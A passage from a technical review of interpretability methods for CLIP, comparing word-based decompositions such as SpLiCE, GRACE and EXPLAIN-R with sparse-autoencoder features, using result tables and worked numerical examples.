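1. Measure the cosine similarity between the image embedding and every word in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each similarity by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the image embedding.
3. Turn the results into positive weights that add up to one.
4. Add up the weighted word embeddings and rotate the sum.

The rebuilt embedding is zDQ, where Q is the rotation. Training fits Q and the gate network together, using a loss with four parts. One part requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to those of other images. Another compares all similarities within a batch:

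‖H̃H̃ᵀ − HHᵀ‖²

The rows of H are the original embeddings and the rows of H̃ are the rebuilt ones, all of length one. The two remaining parts concentrate the weights on few words and make the codes of images in the same category similar. For ImageNet, the categories are the class labels, so GRACE uses class information that SpLiCE doesn't.

The rotation Q brings the words closer to the image embeddings without changing the relations between words. For example, a quarter turn moves "rabbit" from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and "bunny" from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), and their cosine similarity is still 0.8. The similarities between rebuilt images don't depend on Q either. Therefore, only the part of the loss that compares rebuilt embeddings with their originals can determine Q during training.

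Peirone and colleagues tested alternatives to the rotation on videos, which GRACE can also decompose. Without any transformation, faithfulness (the share of unchanged answers) was 67% on a video retrieval test. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 80% but lowered the codes' correlation with human judgements of video similarity from 0.54 to 0.48. The rotation was a compromise, with 78% faithfulness and a correlation of 0.51.

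The gates strongly influence which words appear. GRACE divides the gated similarities by 0.05, then converts them into weights with an exponential function. If two words have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and both gates are fully open, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. If the first word's gate closes, the second gets about 148 times the weight of the first. The network can therefore give high weights to words that help reduce the loss, even if other words match the picture better. Comparing the codes with human judgements is a way to check for this.

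GRACE scored highest in such a comparison on 610 pairs of videos. The similarity between its codes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, against 0.51 for SpLiCE's codes. The original embeddings reached 0.52, but on a different measure, which compares each video with the other's caption. GRACE reached only 0.42 on that measure and SpLiCE 0.45, so the improvement over the original embeddings that Peirone and colleagues report comes at least partly from the change of measure.

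The codes aren't always short, either. With a 2,139-word vocabulary for the videos, the 50 largest weights made up only 73% of the total.

### GRACE, SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R compared

Peirone and colleagues also tested EXPLAIN-R, which Hoang-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A separate model writes several captions for an image, and EXPLAIN-R records how often each word occurs in them. From these frequencies it builds a substitute embedding, trained to have the same similarities to text as CLIP's own. Because the words come from the captioning model, a code can include things that are missing from CLIP's embedding. To avoid this, Peirone and colleagues built a second version that uses the words with the highest CLIP similarity instead.

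The table shows results in percent for CLIP ViT-B/32. GRACE and EXPLAIN-R learned from ImageNet, and the flower and food photographs were new to them. The last column is how often the right COCO caption came first for an image:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet faithfulness | Flowers faithfulness | Food faithfulness | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | – | – | – | 51.9 |
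| SpLiCE | 42.9 | 51.3 | 26.1 | 51.8 | 32.3 |
| EXPLAIN-R, words from captions | 50.8 | 50.2 | 16.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| EXPLAIN-R, words from CLIP | 52.5 | 67.7 | 35.0 | 61.0 | 35.2 |
| GRACE | 48.0 | 60.2 | 41.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |

GRACE did better than SpLiCE in every column, but its rebuilt embeddings still led to a different prediction from CLIP's on about 40% of the ImageNet photographs. For those images, a word code explains the rebuilt embedding's prediction rather than CLIP's.

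The paper's tables show mixed classification results for GRACE and EXPLAIN-R, although its text describes GRACE as consistently better. EXPLAIN-R was more accurate on ImageNet, where its version with words from CLIP was also more faithful. GRACE did better on flowers and food, which suggests that it transfers better to new kinds of image.

EXPLAIN-R was strongest at finding the right COCO image for a caption. It succeeded 47.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the original CLIP and 33.6% for GRACE. But its faithfulness on this task was only 39.7%, compared with 47.4% for GRACE. EXPLAIN-R was nearly as accurate as CLIP but often picked a different image, probably because the captioning model added information of its own. This may not matter for a readable search engine, but it is a drawback in an explanation of CLIP.

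Part of GRACE's lead over SpLiCE comes from the vocabulary. In the table, GRACE uses 18,490 words and phrases from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures, while SpLiCE uses its LAION vocabulary. When GRACE used LAION words too, its faithfulness hardly changed on ImageNet (59.9%) and fell slightly on food (64.8%). On flowers it fell to 31.9%, reducing GRACE's lead over SpLiCE from about 16 points to 6. Specialised subjects appear to be an exception to Peirone and colleagues' claim that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary.

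The strongest words for some ImageNet classes also point to gaps in the vocabulary. "Casio g" had a high weight for digital watches, but also for cassette players and oscilloscopes. It may have stood in for "device with a digital display". "Tokyo" was the strongest word for rickshaws, and "chile" and "indonesia" were among the strongest for volcanoes. These place names could reflect associations in CLIP or places the photographs show.

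To measure repetition, Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 groups of related words. With the gates, the 25 strongest words for a class typically came from 16 groups, compared with 9 without them. The gates therefore reduce near-synonyms, though a list that covers more groups may also contain more words unrelated to the picture.

### What changes when CLIP learns a prompt

A word code can also describe the text embedding that represents a class. This is useful for learned prompts. The CoOp method replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors and adjusts them until CLIP classifies a set of training images better, so the resulting prompt is no longer readable text.

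Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, decomposed each class prompt before and after CoOp training, using SpLiCE's objective and 10,000 words from LAION captions. All the embeddings come from text, so a single average is enough for centring. They used CLIP with a ResNet-50, one of the oldest versions. They trained on 16 images per class from each of eleven datasets.

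On average, only 1.6 of a prompt's ten strongest words were still in the top ten after training. Another 6.8 fell below rank 100, and about as many words from below rank 100 replaced them. An average of 3.1 words stayed in the top ten for pet breeds, but only 0.3 for satellite images. The prompt for "annual crop land" lost "farmland" and "crops" and gained "defend" and "baseman". The prompt for a Fiat convertible kept "fiat" and "convertible", but "typewriter" moved up.

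Taken literally, the new words would mean that CLIP recognises farmland by its similarity to baseball players. Similar words can replace each other after a small change, as "rabbit" and "bunny" did in the example, but "baseman" and "farmland" aren't similar. More likely, training moved the prompt in a direction that no word describes, and the regression approximated that direction by combining many loosely related words. The general vocabulary may also lack words for satellite images. The codes had about 450 non-zero weights and reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original embedding. Kamiya and colleagues point out that 450 words are not a concise explanation, and they didn't test how much of the prompt the top ten words capture.

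They didn't test whether removing the new words changes accuracy. One could subtract the "baseman" part from the learned prompt and classify the satellite images again. If accuracy stayed the same, the word would be a by-product of the regression. One could also decompose prompts that differ only slightly, such as "a photo of a" and "a picture of a". If their top words also changed a lot, the method would be too unstable to reveal much about training.

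Kamiya and colleagues found that prompts changed more on datasets where accuracy rose more, with a correlation of 0.64. They treat this result as exploratory. It comes from only eleven datasets, and the satellite image dataset had both the largest changes in top words and the largest accuracy gain (60 percentage points).

They also give a formula for the words that could affect the score most. Let x be the image embedding, t the prompt's embedding and d a word's atom, all of length one. Adding a little of d to the prompt changes the similarity between image and prompt in proportion to

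x · d − (x · t)(t · d)

Suppose the prompt is exactly "rabbit", (1, 0), and the image is photograph A, (0.96, 0.28). For "rabbit" the result is 0.96 − 0.96 × 1 = 0, because adding more of the same word changes only the length of the prompt's vector, which doesn't affect CLIP's similarity score. For "bunny" it is 0.936 − 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.168, so adding "bunny" brings the prompt closer to the image. This may be why words other than the class name tend to move up. But CoOp adjusts the prompt's input vectors rather than these weights, so the formula is only a rough guide to what training does.

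### Models without a text encoder

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed how to connect vision models that lack a text encoder, as DINOv2 does, to CLIP. They passed ImageNet pictures through both a vision model and CLIP, and fitted a matrix W and an offset b that predict CLIP's embedding c from the other model's embedding h:

minimise the average of ‖hW + b − c‖² over the training images

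After that, the map can convert the vision model's embedding of any new image into one that can be compared with the text embedding of any word. In principle, SpLiCE could also decompose the converted embedding. A map in the other direction, from CLIP to the vision model, worked less well, possibly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer coordinates than those of most other models in the study.

The maps often predicted CLIP's embeddings with an R² above 0.6. Models trained without any labels could then sort pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects or carnivores, with 85% accuracy. In most cases they recognised colours better than CLIP. The map only approximates CLIP's image embeddings, so this advantage probably comes from the vision models. But most models were only slightly better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent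 digits. The map could also be the cause, because ImageNet contains few examples of digits for it to learn from.

Moayeri and colleagues used only linear maps with an offset because a more flexible map could change the meaning of an embedding. Even a linear map can add concepts that the vision model doesn't represent, because it learns which things occur together in the training images. Suppose a vision model has a coordinate for white fur but none for snow, and CLIP's "snow" coordinate averages 0.8 in training images where the white-fur coordinate is 1, and 0 where it is 0. The best-fitting map then turns white fur into 0.8 of "snow". A picture of a white rabbit on a carpet would get "snow" in its code, although it doesn't show any.

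The map can also lose information. It keeps only what helps predict CLIP's embedding, so features that CLIP lacks tend to disappear. This might happen to some of the DINOv2 features for perspective and viewpoint, which had no clear counterpart in SigLIP. A word code produced through the map therefore describes what the two models have in common, plus any associations the map learned. Testing the map on pictures that break common associations, such as white animals indoors, would show how serious a problem these learned associations are.

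Recent papers still use these maps. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maps a classifier's features into CLIP's space and compares them with descriptions that a language model and a vision-language model propose for each image. This avoids a fixed vocabulary, but the explanation can only be one of the proposed descriptions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions and averages the embeddings of several captions for each concept, so the result depends less on the wording of any one caption.

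Some newer models don't need a separate map. DINOv3 is already aligned to text, and TIPSv2 aligns even its patch embeddings, so Peirone and colleagues could use GRACE to show where in a picture each word applies. But DINOv3 was aligned to text only after it was trained on images, so a word in its code could still come from the alignment instead of the visual features.

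## Do learned features or words explain a model's behaviour better?

The table below compares learned dictionaries with word dictionaries. Most of its results come from separate studies with different CLIP models, so they show rough tendencies rather than exact differences:

| Question | Learned dictionary | Word dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the embedding does it recover? | R² of 0.86 for CLIP with 60 non-zero weights | SpLiCE was often no closer to the original than a dictionary of random directions |
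| How much of the prediction does it recover? | ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% in one study and from 60% to 35% in another | ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% to 42.9% with SpLiCE and to 48.0% with GRACE |
| How many terms does it need? | over 900 for the first accuracy result, 20 for the second | usually 5 to 35 with SpLiCE |
| Do the terms have names? | only after a person or a program adds them | yes, from the start |
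| Can it show something nobody listed? | yes, if the training images contain enough examples | no, except as a residual or through unexpected words |
| Does another run give the same terms? | only in part | yes, with the same vocabulary and average embeddings |
| Which models does it apply to? | any model that produces embeddings | CLIP-type models, or models that someone has connected to text |

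The number of terms may matter more for accuracy than the kind of dictionary. PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), rebuilds CLIP embeddings from the text embeddings of short phrases. CLIP classified 72.89% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the rebuilt embeddings, compared with 72.90% with the originals.

But PCBM-ReD used at least 650 non-zero weights per image, and this CLIP model's embeddings have only 768 numbers. Any 768 vectors can rebuild every such embedding exactly if none is a weighted sum of the others, even when the vectors come from phrases unrelated to the picture. So the near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that the phrases describe what CLIP uses. The standard search algorithm behind PCBM-ReD also allows negative weights, which SpLiCE rules out.

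The size of the CLIP model matters too. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) found that, with the same number of concepts, a decomposition derived from data rebuilt ImageNet embeddings less closely for a model with 768 numbers per embedding than for one with 512. A fair comparison of words and learned features would therefore need the same model and codes of the same length.

### Naming an atom by its nearest word

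A learned feature needs a name before it can appear in a written explanation. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) automated this step for CLIP. They trained a ReLU SAE on CLIP's output embeddings of images from CC3M, using 8,192 atoms for the ResNet-50 version. They then embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each atom the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it.

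This works despite the modality gap, probably because the gap changes an atom's similarity to every word by about the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the words mostly unchanged.

Rao and colleagues tested 15 of the features in a survey with 22 responses, showing the twelve top images for each feature. People found the features more consistent than raw CLIP coordinates, and their names more accurate. Features that were less similar to their assigned word were also less consistent. Low similarity can therefore serve as a warning, because the method names every feature, including those that represent nothing recognisable. For example, the survey's instructions included a feature named "specified", whose images had no clear concept in common.

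A recognisable feature can also get a wrong name if the right word is missing from the vocabulary. Two features were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding these two phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the correct name. When the researchers instead removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of these types. Someone who saw "prague" in the explanation of a photograph might wrongly conclude that CLIP had recognised the city.

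A single word is also too little for a combination, such as the red apple in the example from Gentile and colleagues.

Rao and colleagues also compared their named features with words, using photographs labelled for 102 scene attributes. They scored each image by dividing the number of attributes both predicted and labelled by the number predicted, labelled or both. The named features scored 18.3%. Comparing the image embedding with each attribute's text embedding, without an SAE, scored 22.0%. The direct comparison with text may therefore work better for someone who already has a list of concepts to look for.

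*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) also uses nearest words, but to name the axes of a rotated embedding space instead of SAE atoms. The rotated space has as many axes as the original, and the rotation is trained so that a few axes are enough to reconstruct each embedding. For one photograph of a dog, the names from a Matryoshka SAE included "marley" and "petrol", while the rotated axes gave "dog", "husky" and "wolf". "Marley" may be related to the photograph, since it is the name of the dog in a popular film. People preferred the words from the rotated axes in one user study and judged more of them relevant in another.

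The rotation keeps the axes with the largest values, whether positive or negative, but the word nearest to each axis describes only its positive direction. If the axis named "wolf" has a large negative value, the image embedding points away from "wolf", so the name alone would be misleading.

### Naming a feature from its images

PCBM-ReD starts from the images that activate a feature instead of the atom's direction:

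1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of the dataset and find the 20 images with the highest weight for each feature.
2. Ask Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that can process images, to describe what identifies the object in each picture.
3. Ask a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, to turn the 20 descriptions into ten candidate phrases.
4. Ask DeepSeek-V3 to rate each phrase from 1 to 10 for the classification task, and keep those above 6.
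5. Select the phrases whose text embeddings together rebuild the image embeddings best.

PCBM-ReD's final code weights the phrases rather than the SAE's features, so the method is a word dictionary whose vocabulary comes from learned features.

Top images can make a feature look clearer than it is, and PCBM-ReD has the same weakness. Its prompts can also keep backgrounds out of the explanations. The step 2 prompt is about the object, so the descriptions may leave out the background. The step 4 prompt includes an instruction to avoid "shortcut" features such as unrelated backgrounds. This makes the explanations look more sensible, but it can hide the shortcut that a user needs to know about.

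Some phrases also fit their classes poorly. One of the top three phrases for a photograph of a Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In a study, 39 volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher overall than those from LaBo, which uses concepts that a language model wrote without seeing any images. For food, they rated LaBo's higher. Gong and colleagues suggest that the image model had difficulty describing a dish without naming it, whereas LaBo's concepts could include ingredients.

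### Classifiers that predict only from concepts

Most direct comparisons of words and learned features use concept bottleneck models. Such a model computes a score for each concept in an image and predicts the class from these scores alone, usually with a linear layer. The scores can come from texts chosen for the task, as in LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM, or from SAE features, as in DN-CBM, the classifier that Rao and colleagues built on their named features. The table shows accuracy in percent with two CLIP backbones. Places365 is a collection of scenes, and the linear probe predicts directly from CLIP's embeddings:

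| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, Places365 | ResNet-50, CIFAR100 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, Places365 | ViT-B/16, CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 55.1 | 83.1 |
| LF-CBM (texts) | 67.5 | 49.0 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo (texts) | 68.9 | – | 69.1 | 78.9 | – | 81.2 |
| CDM (texts) | 72.2 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 52.6 | 80.5 |
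| DN-CBM (SAE features) | 72.9 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 79.5 | 55.1 | 82.1 |

DN-CBM had the highest accuracy of the four bottleneck models in five of the six columns, often by a small margin. The order can change with the backbone. With the larger ViT-L/14, LaBo beat DN-CBM on ImageNet, 84.0% to 83.6%. PCBM-ReD reached 84.5% with the same backbone and at least 650 phrases per image.

The results also depend on what the images show. When Gong and colleagues compared methods on the CUB bird photographs using a ResNet-50, DN-CBM scored 68.4%, CDM 72.3% and PCBM-ReD 72.0%. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DN-CBM's SAE, which they trained on general web images, lacks fine-grained concepts such as bird body parts. PCBM-ReD trains its SAE on the target dataset.

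These accuracies are a poor measure of how good the explanations are. Shuffling the concept names would make every explanation wrong without changing any predictions. DN-CBM's bottleneck is also wide, with 8,192 features for embeddings of only 1,024 numbers, so the linear layer may have nearly all the information that a linear probe has. A concept bottleneck model is a new classifier, so its weights don't explain how an existing classifier trained on the same embeddings works.

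In a better-controlled test, Gong and colleagues compared phrases from three sources: learned features, a language model, and WordNet, a lexical database. They filtered and selected the phrases in the same way for each source and built dictionaries of equal size. The phrases from learned features gave the highest average accuracy on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and CUB. Accuracy almost stopped rising at about 300 phrases, and even 50 gave reasonable results. Accuracy fell when the learned features came from a different image encoder, which suggests that a good vocabulary depends on the model. The results support discovering concepts from data, but the experiment didn't compare learned atoms with words, because every version rebuilt the embeddings from text.

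### An invented classifier that relies on background texture

In an invented example, a classifier computes a score for "hare". Most of the hare photographs in its training set came from one wildlife camera, whose pictures have a faint background texture. The word dictionary has no entry for this texture.

In a simple example, embeddings have three coordinates, for the animal, the grass and the texture. A new photograph has the embedding (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), and the class vector is (0.3, 0.2, 1.5). The class score is their dot product, 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.6, and the texture contributes three quarters of it.

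The word dictionary contains "hare" at (1, 0, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1, 0). The learned dictionary contains atom A at (1, 0, 0) and atom B at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Atom B combines grass and texture because the two usually occurred together in the SAE's training images. For simplicity, each method finds the best possible weights without a penalty:

| | Word dictionary | Contribution | Learned dictionary | Contribution |
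|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term | "hare", weight 1.0 | 0.30 | atom A, weight 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Second term | "grass", weight 0.5 | 0.10 | atom B, weight 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0.8) | 1.20 | (0, −0.064, 0.048) | 0.06 |
| Total | | 1.60 | | 1.60 |

A reader who sees only the words "hare" and "grass" would think that the classifier works as intended. But the residual accounts for 1.2 of the 1.6 points, so this explanation is incomplete. A word-based explanation should therefore always report the residual's contribution along with the words.

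The learned dictionary explains almost the whole score, but atom B still needs a name. Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with "grass" and 0 with "hare", so the nearest-word method would label it "grass". The explanation would then attribute 1.24 points to grass, which contributes only 0.1. In this case, a reader relying on the automatic name would miss the problem that the SAE detected.

PCBM-ReD would probably miss the texture too. The image descriptions would focus on the hare, and the rating step would tend to remove any phrase about the background. The method then discards the residual and trains a new classifier on the rebuilt embeddings. If no remaining phrase captured the texture, the new classifier couldn't use it. The explanations could then be correct for the new classifier without showing what the original one relies on.

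A person could find the error by looking at photographs with a high weight for atom B, or by comparing two edits. Subtracting atom B's contribution lowers the original classifier's score from 1.6 to 0.36, while subtracting "grass" lowers it only to 1.5, which shows that something other than grass matters. The example favours the SAE, however, because it assumes the texture was common enough in the training images for the SAE to learn atom B. Otherwise the texture would end up in the residual of both methods.

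When a background does have a name, automatic naming can work well enough to correct a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph of a landbird had a land background and every waterbird had water. They allowed five features per class. The features for "waterbird" were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", and those for "landbird" included "sparrow" and "forest". They then removed every feature whose name didn't refer to a bird:

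| Test images | All features | Only bird features | No bird features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

The names were accurate enough to separate the birds from the backgrounds, even if some were inexact. For example, "canoeing" probably stands for open water.

### Do learned dictionaries contain the concepts people specify?

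*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares learned features with human-specified concepts geometrically. All sums of a dictionary's atoms with non-negative weights form a cone. A concept bottleneck model has a direction for each of its concepts, so these directions form a cone as well. If the SAE's cone contains the concept cone, some non-negative combination of SAE atoms can rebuild every specified concept. The coverage score measures how close a dictionary comes to this:

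coverage = Σ‖v̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖²

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, and v̂ᵢ is the closest non-negative weighted sum of SAE atoms, calculated with a small penalty on the weights. Suppose an SAE has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the penalty is zero. The concept (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone because it equals 0.35 times the first atom plus 0.75 times the second. The concept (0, 1) lies outside it, and the closest point in the cone is (0.48, 0.64), with a squared length of 0.64. Coverage is (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82. The first concept is fully covered even though neither atom matches it, so high coverage doesn't mean the SAE has a separate feature for each concept.

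The researchers trained concept bottleneck models with 168 labelled attributes for CUB and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet, where a vision-language model had supplied the labels. They compared these with SAEs on a ResNet-50, a ViT and DINOv2. Besides coverage, they measured how well a linear regression could predict the concept scores from the SAE's codes. The results for TopK SAEs on ImageNet show a problem with coverage:

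| Model | Coverage, trained SAE | Coverage, untrained SAE | Regression R², trained SAE | Regression R², untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Untrained SAEs had much higher coverage because random atoms point in all directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, once there are clearly more than twice as many random atoms as dimensions, their cone almost certainly fills the entire space and so contains every possible concept, including meaningless ones. The regression distinguishes trained from untrained SAEs much better. The paper therefore recommends using several measures together.

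Its findings on sparsity come from TopK SAEs with different limits on the number of active atoms. The SAE for ResNet-50 on ImageNet had 8,192 atoms. As the share of active atoms rose from 0.12% to 10%, coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.96. The regression's R² peaked at 0.79 with 1.2% to 2.4% of atoms active, and fell to 0.76 at 10%. Individual atoms aligned best with individual concepts at 1.2%, and less well when more were active.

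The paper recommends an intermediate sparsity of about 0.01% to 0.05%, which must be a slip because 0.01% of 8,192 atoms is less than one. The settings in its tables suggest the intended range is 1% to 5%, or about 80 to 410 atoms per image. Codes of this length recover the specified concepts relatively well, but few people would read 80 terms to understand one prediction.

The researchers also tested dictionaries with one to eight times as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions. Coverage and R² rose with dictionary size, but individual atoms matched individual concepts slightly less well. They recommend about twice as many atoms as dimensions, since larger dictionaries brought little further gain. Klotz and colleagues also favoured medium-sized dictionaries. But the coverage results only weakly support any particular size, because coverage can rise without the features becoming more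 meaningful.

The directions in the human-specified cone come from classifiers trained on labels, not from text embeddings. The study therefore measures how much of a given set of concepts an SAE recovers, not how SAEs compare with word dictionaries. For CLIP, the same measures could easily be applied to SpLiCE's dictionary.

### What each approach does best

The best argument for words is that people can immediately read and check the explanation. Two research groups that use the same vocabulary and average embeddings get the same dictionary, so a weight on "grass" refers to the same text embedding for both. Kamiya and colleagues could therefore use the same list of words to compare a prompt before and after training. Retraining an SAE, by contrast, can replace many of its features. Words also make it possible to measure what an explanation omits, because whatever the vocabulary can't express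 stays in the residual. And when a learned feature is named from a vocabulary, any written description that uses the name is limited by that vocabulary too.

The case for learned features is strongest when people don't know in advance what to look for. SAEs found perspective cues in DINOv2, as well as features that are active only around an animal, without anyone having to list them first. Even if no word fits such a feature, a researcher can show it through images and test it by editing. SAEs also work on individual patches and at intermediate layers, where CLIP's text embeddings usually can't be used directly as atoms. For someone searching for an unknown cause of errors, these advantages probably outweigh the extra work of naming and checking the features.

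These studies lack several comparisons that would directly help in choosing between learned features and words. None compares SpLiCE or GRACE with a current SAE using the same CLIP model, number of non-zero weights and unchanged classifier, and counts how many predictions stay the same. The tests of concept bottleneck models come closest, but they use newly trained classifiers and mostly different numbers of concepts. The user studies compare word-based methods with each other or learned dictionaries with each other, apart from PCBM-ReD, which is a hybrid. They test whether the terms fit a picture or seem relevant to the prediction, but not whether people can use them to predict when the model will fail.
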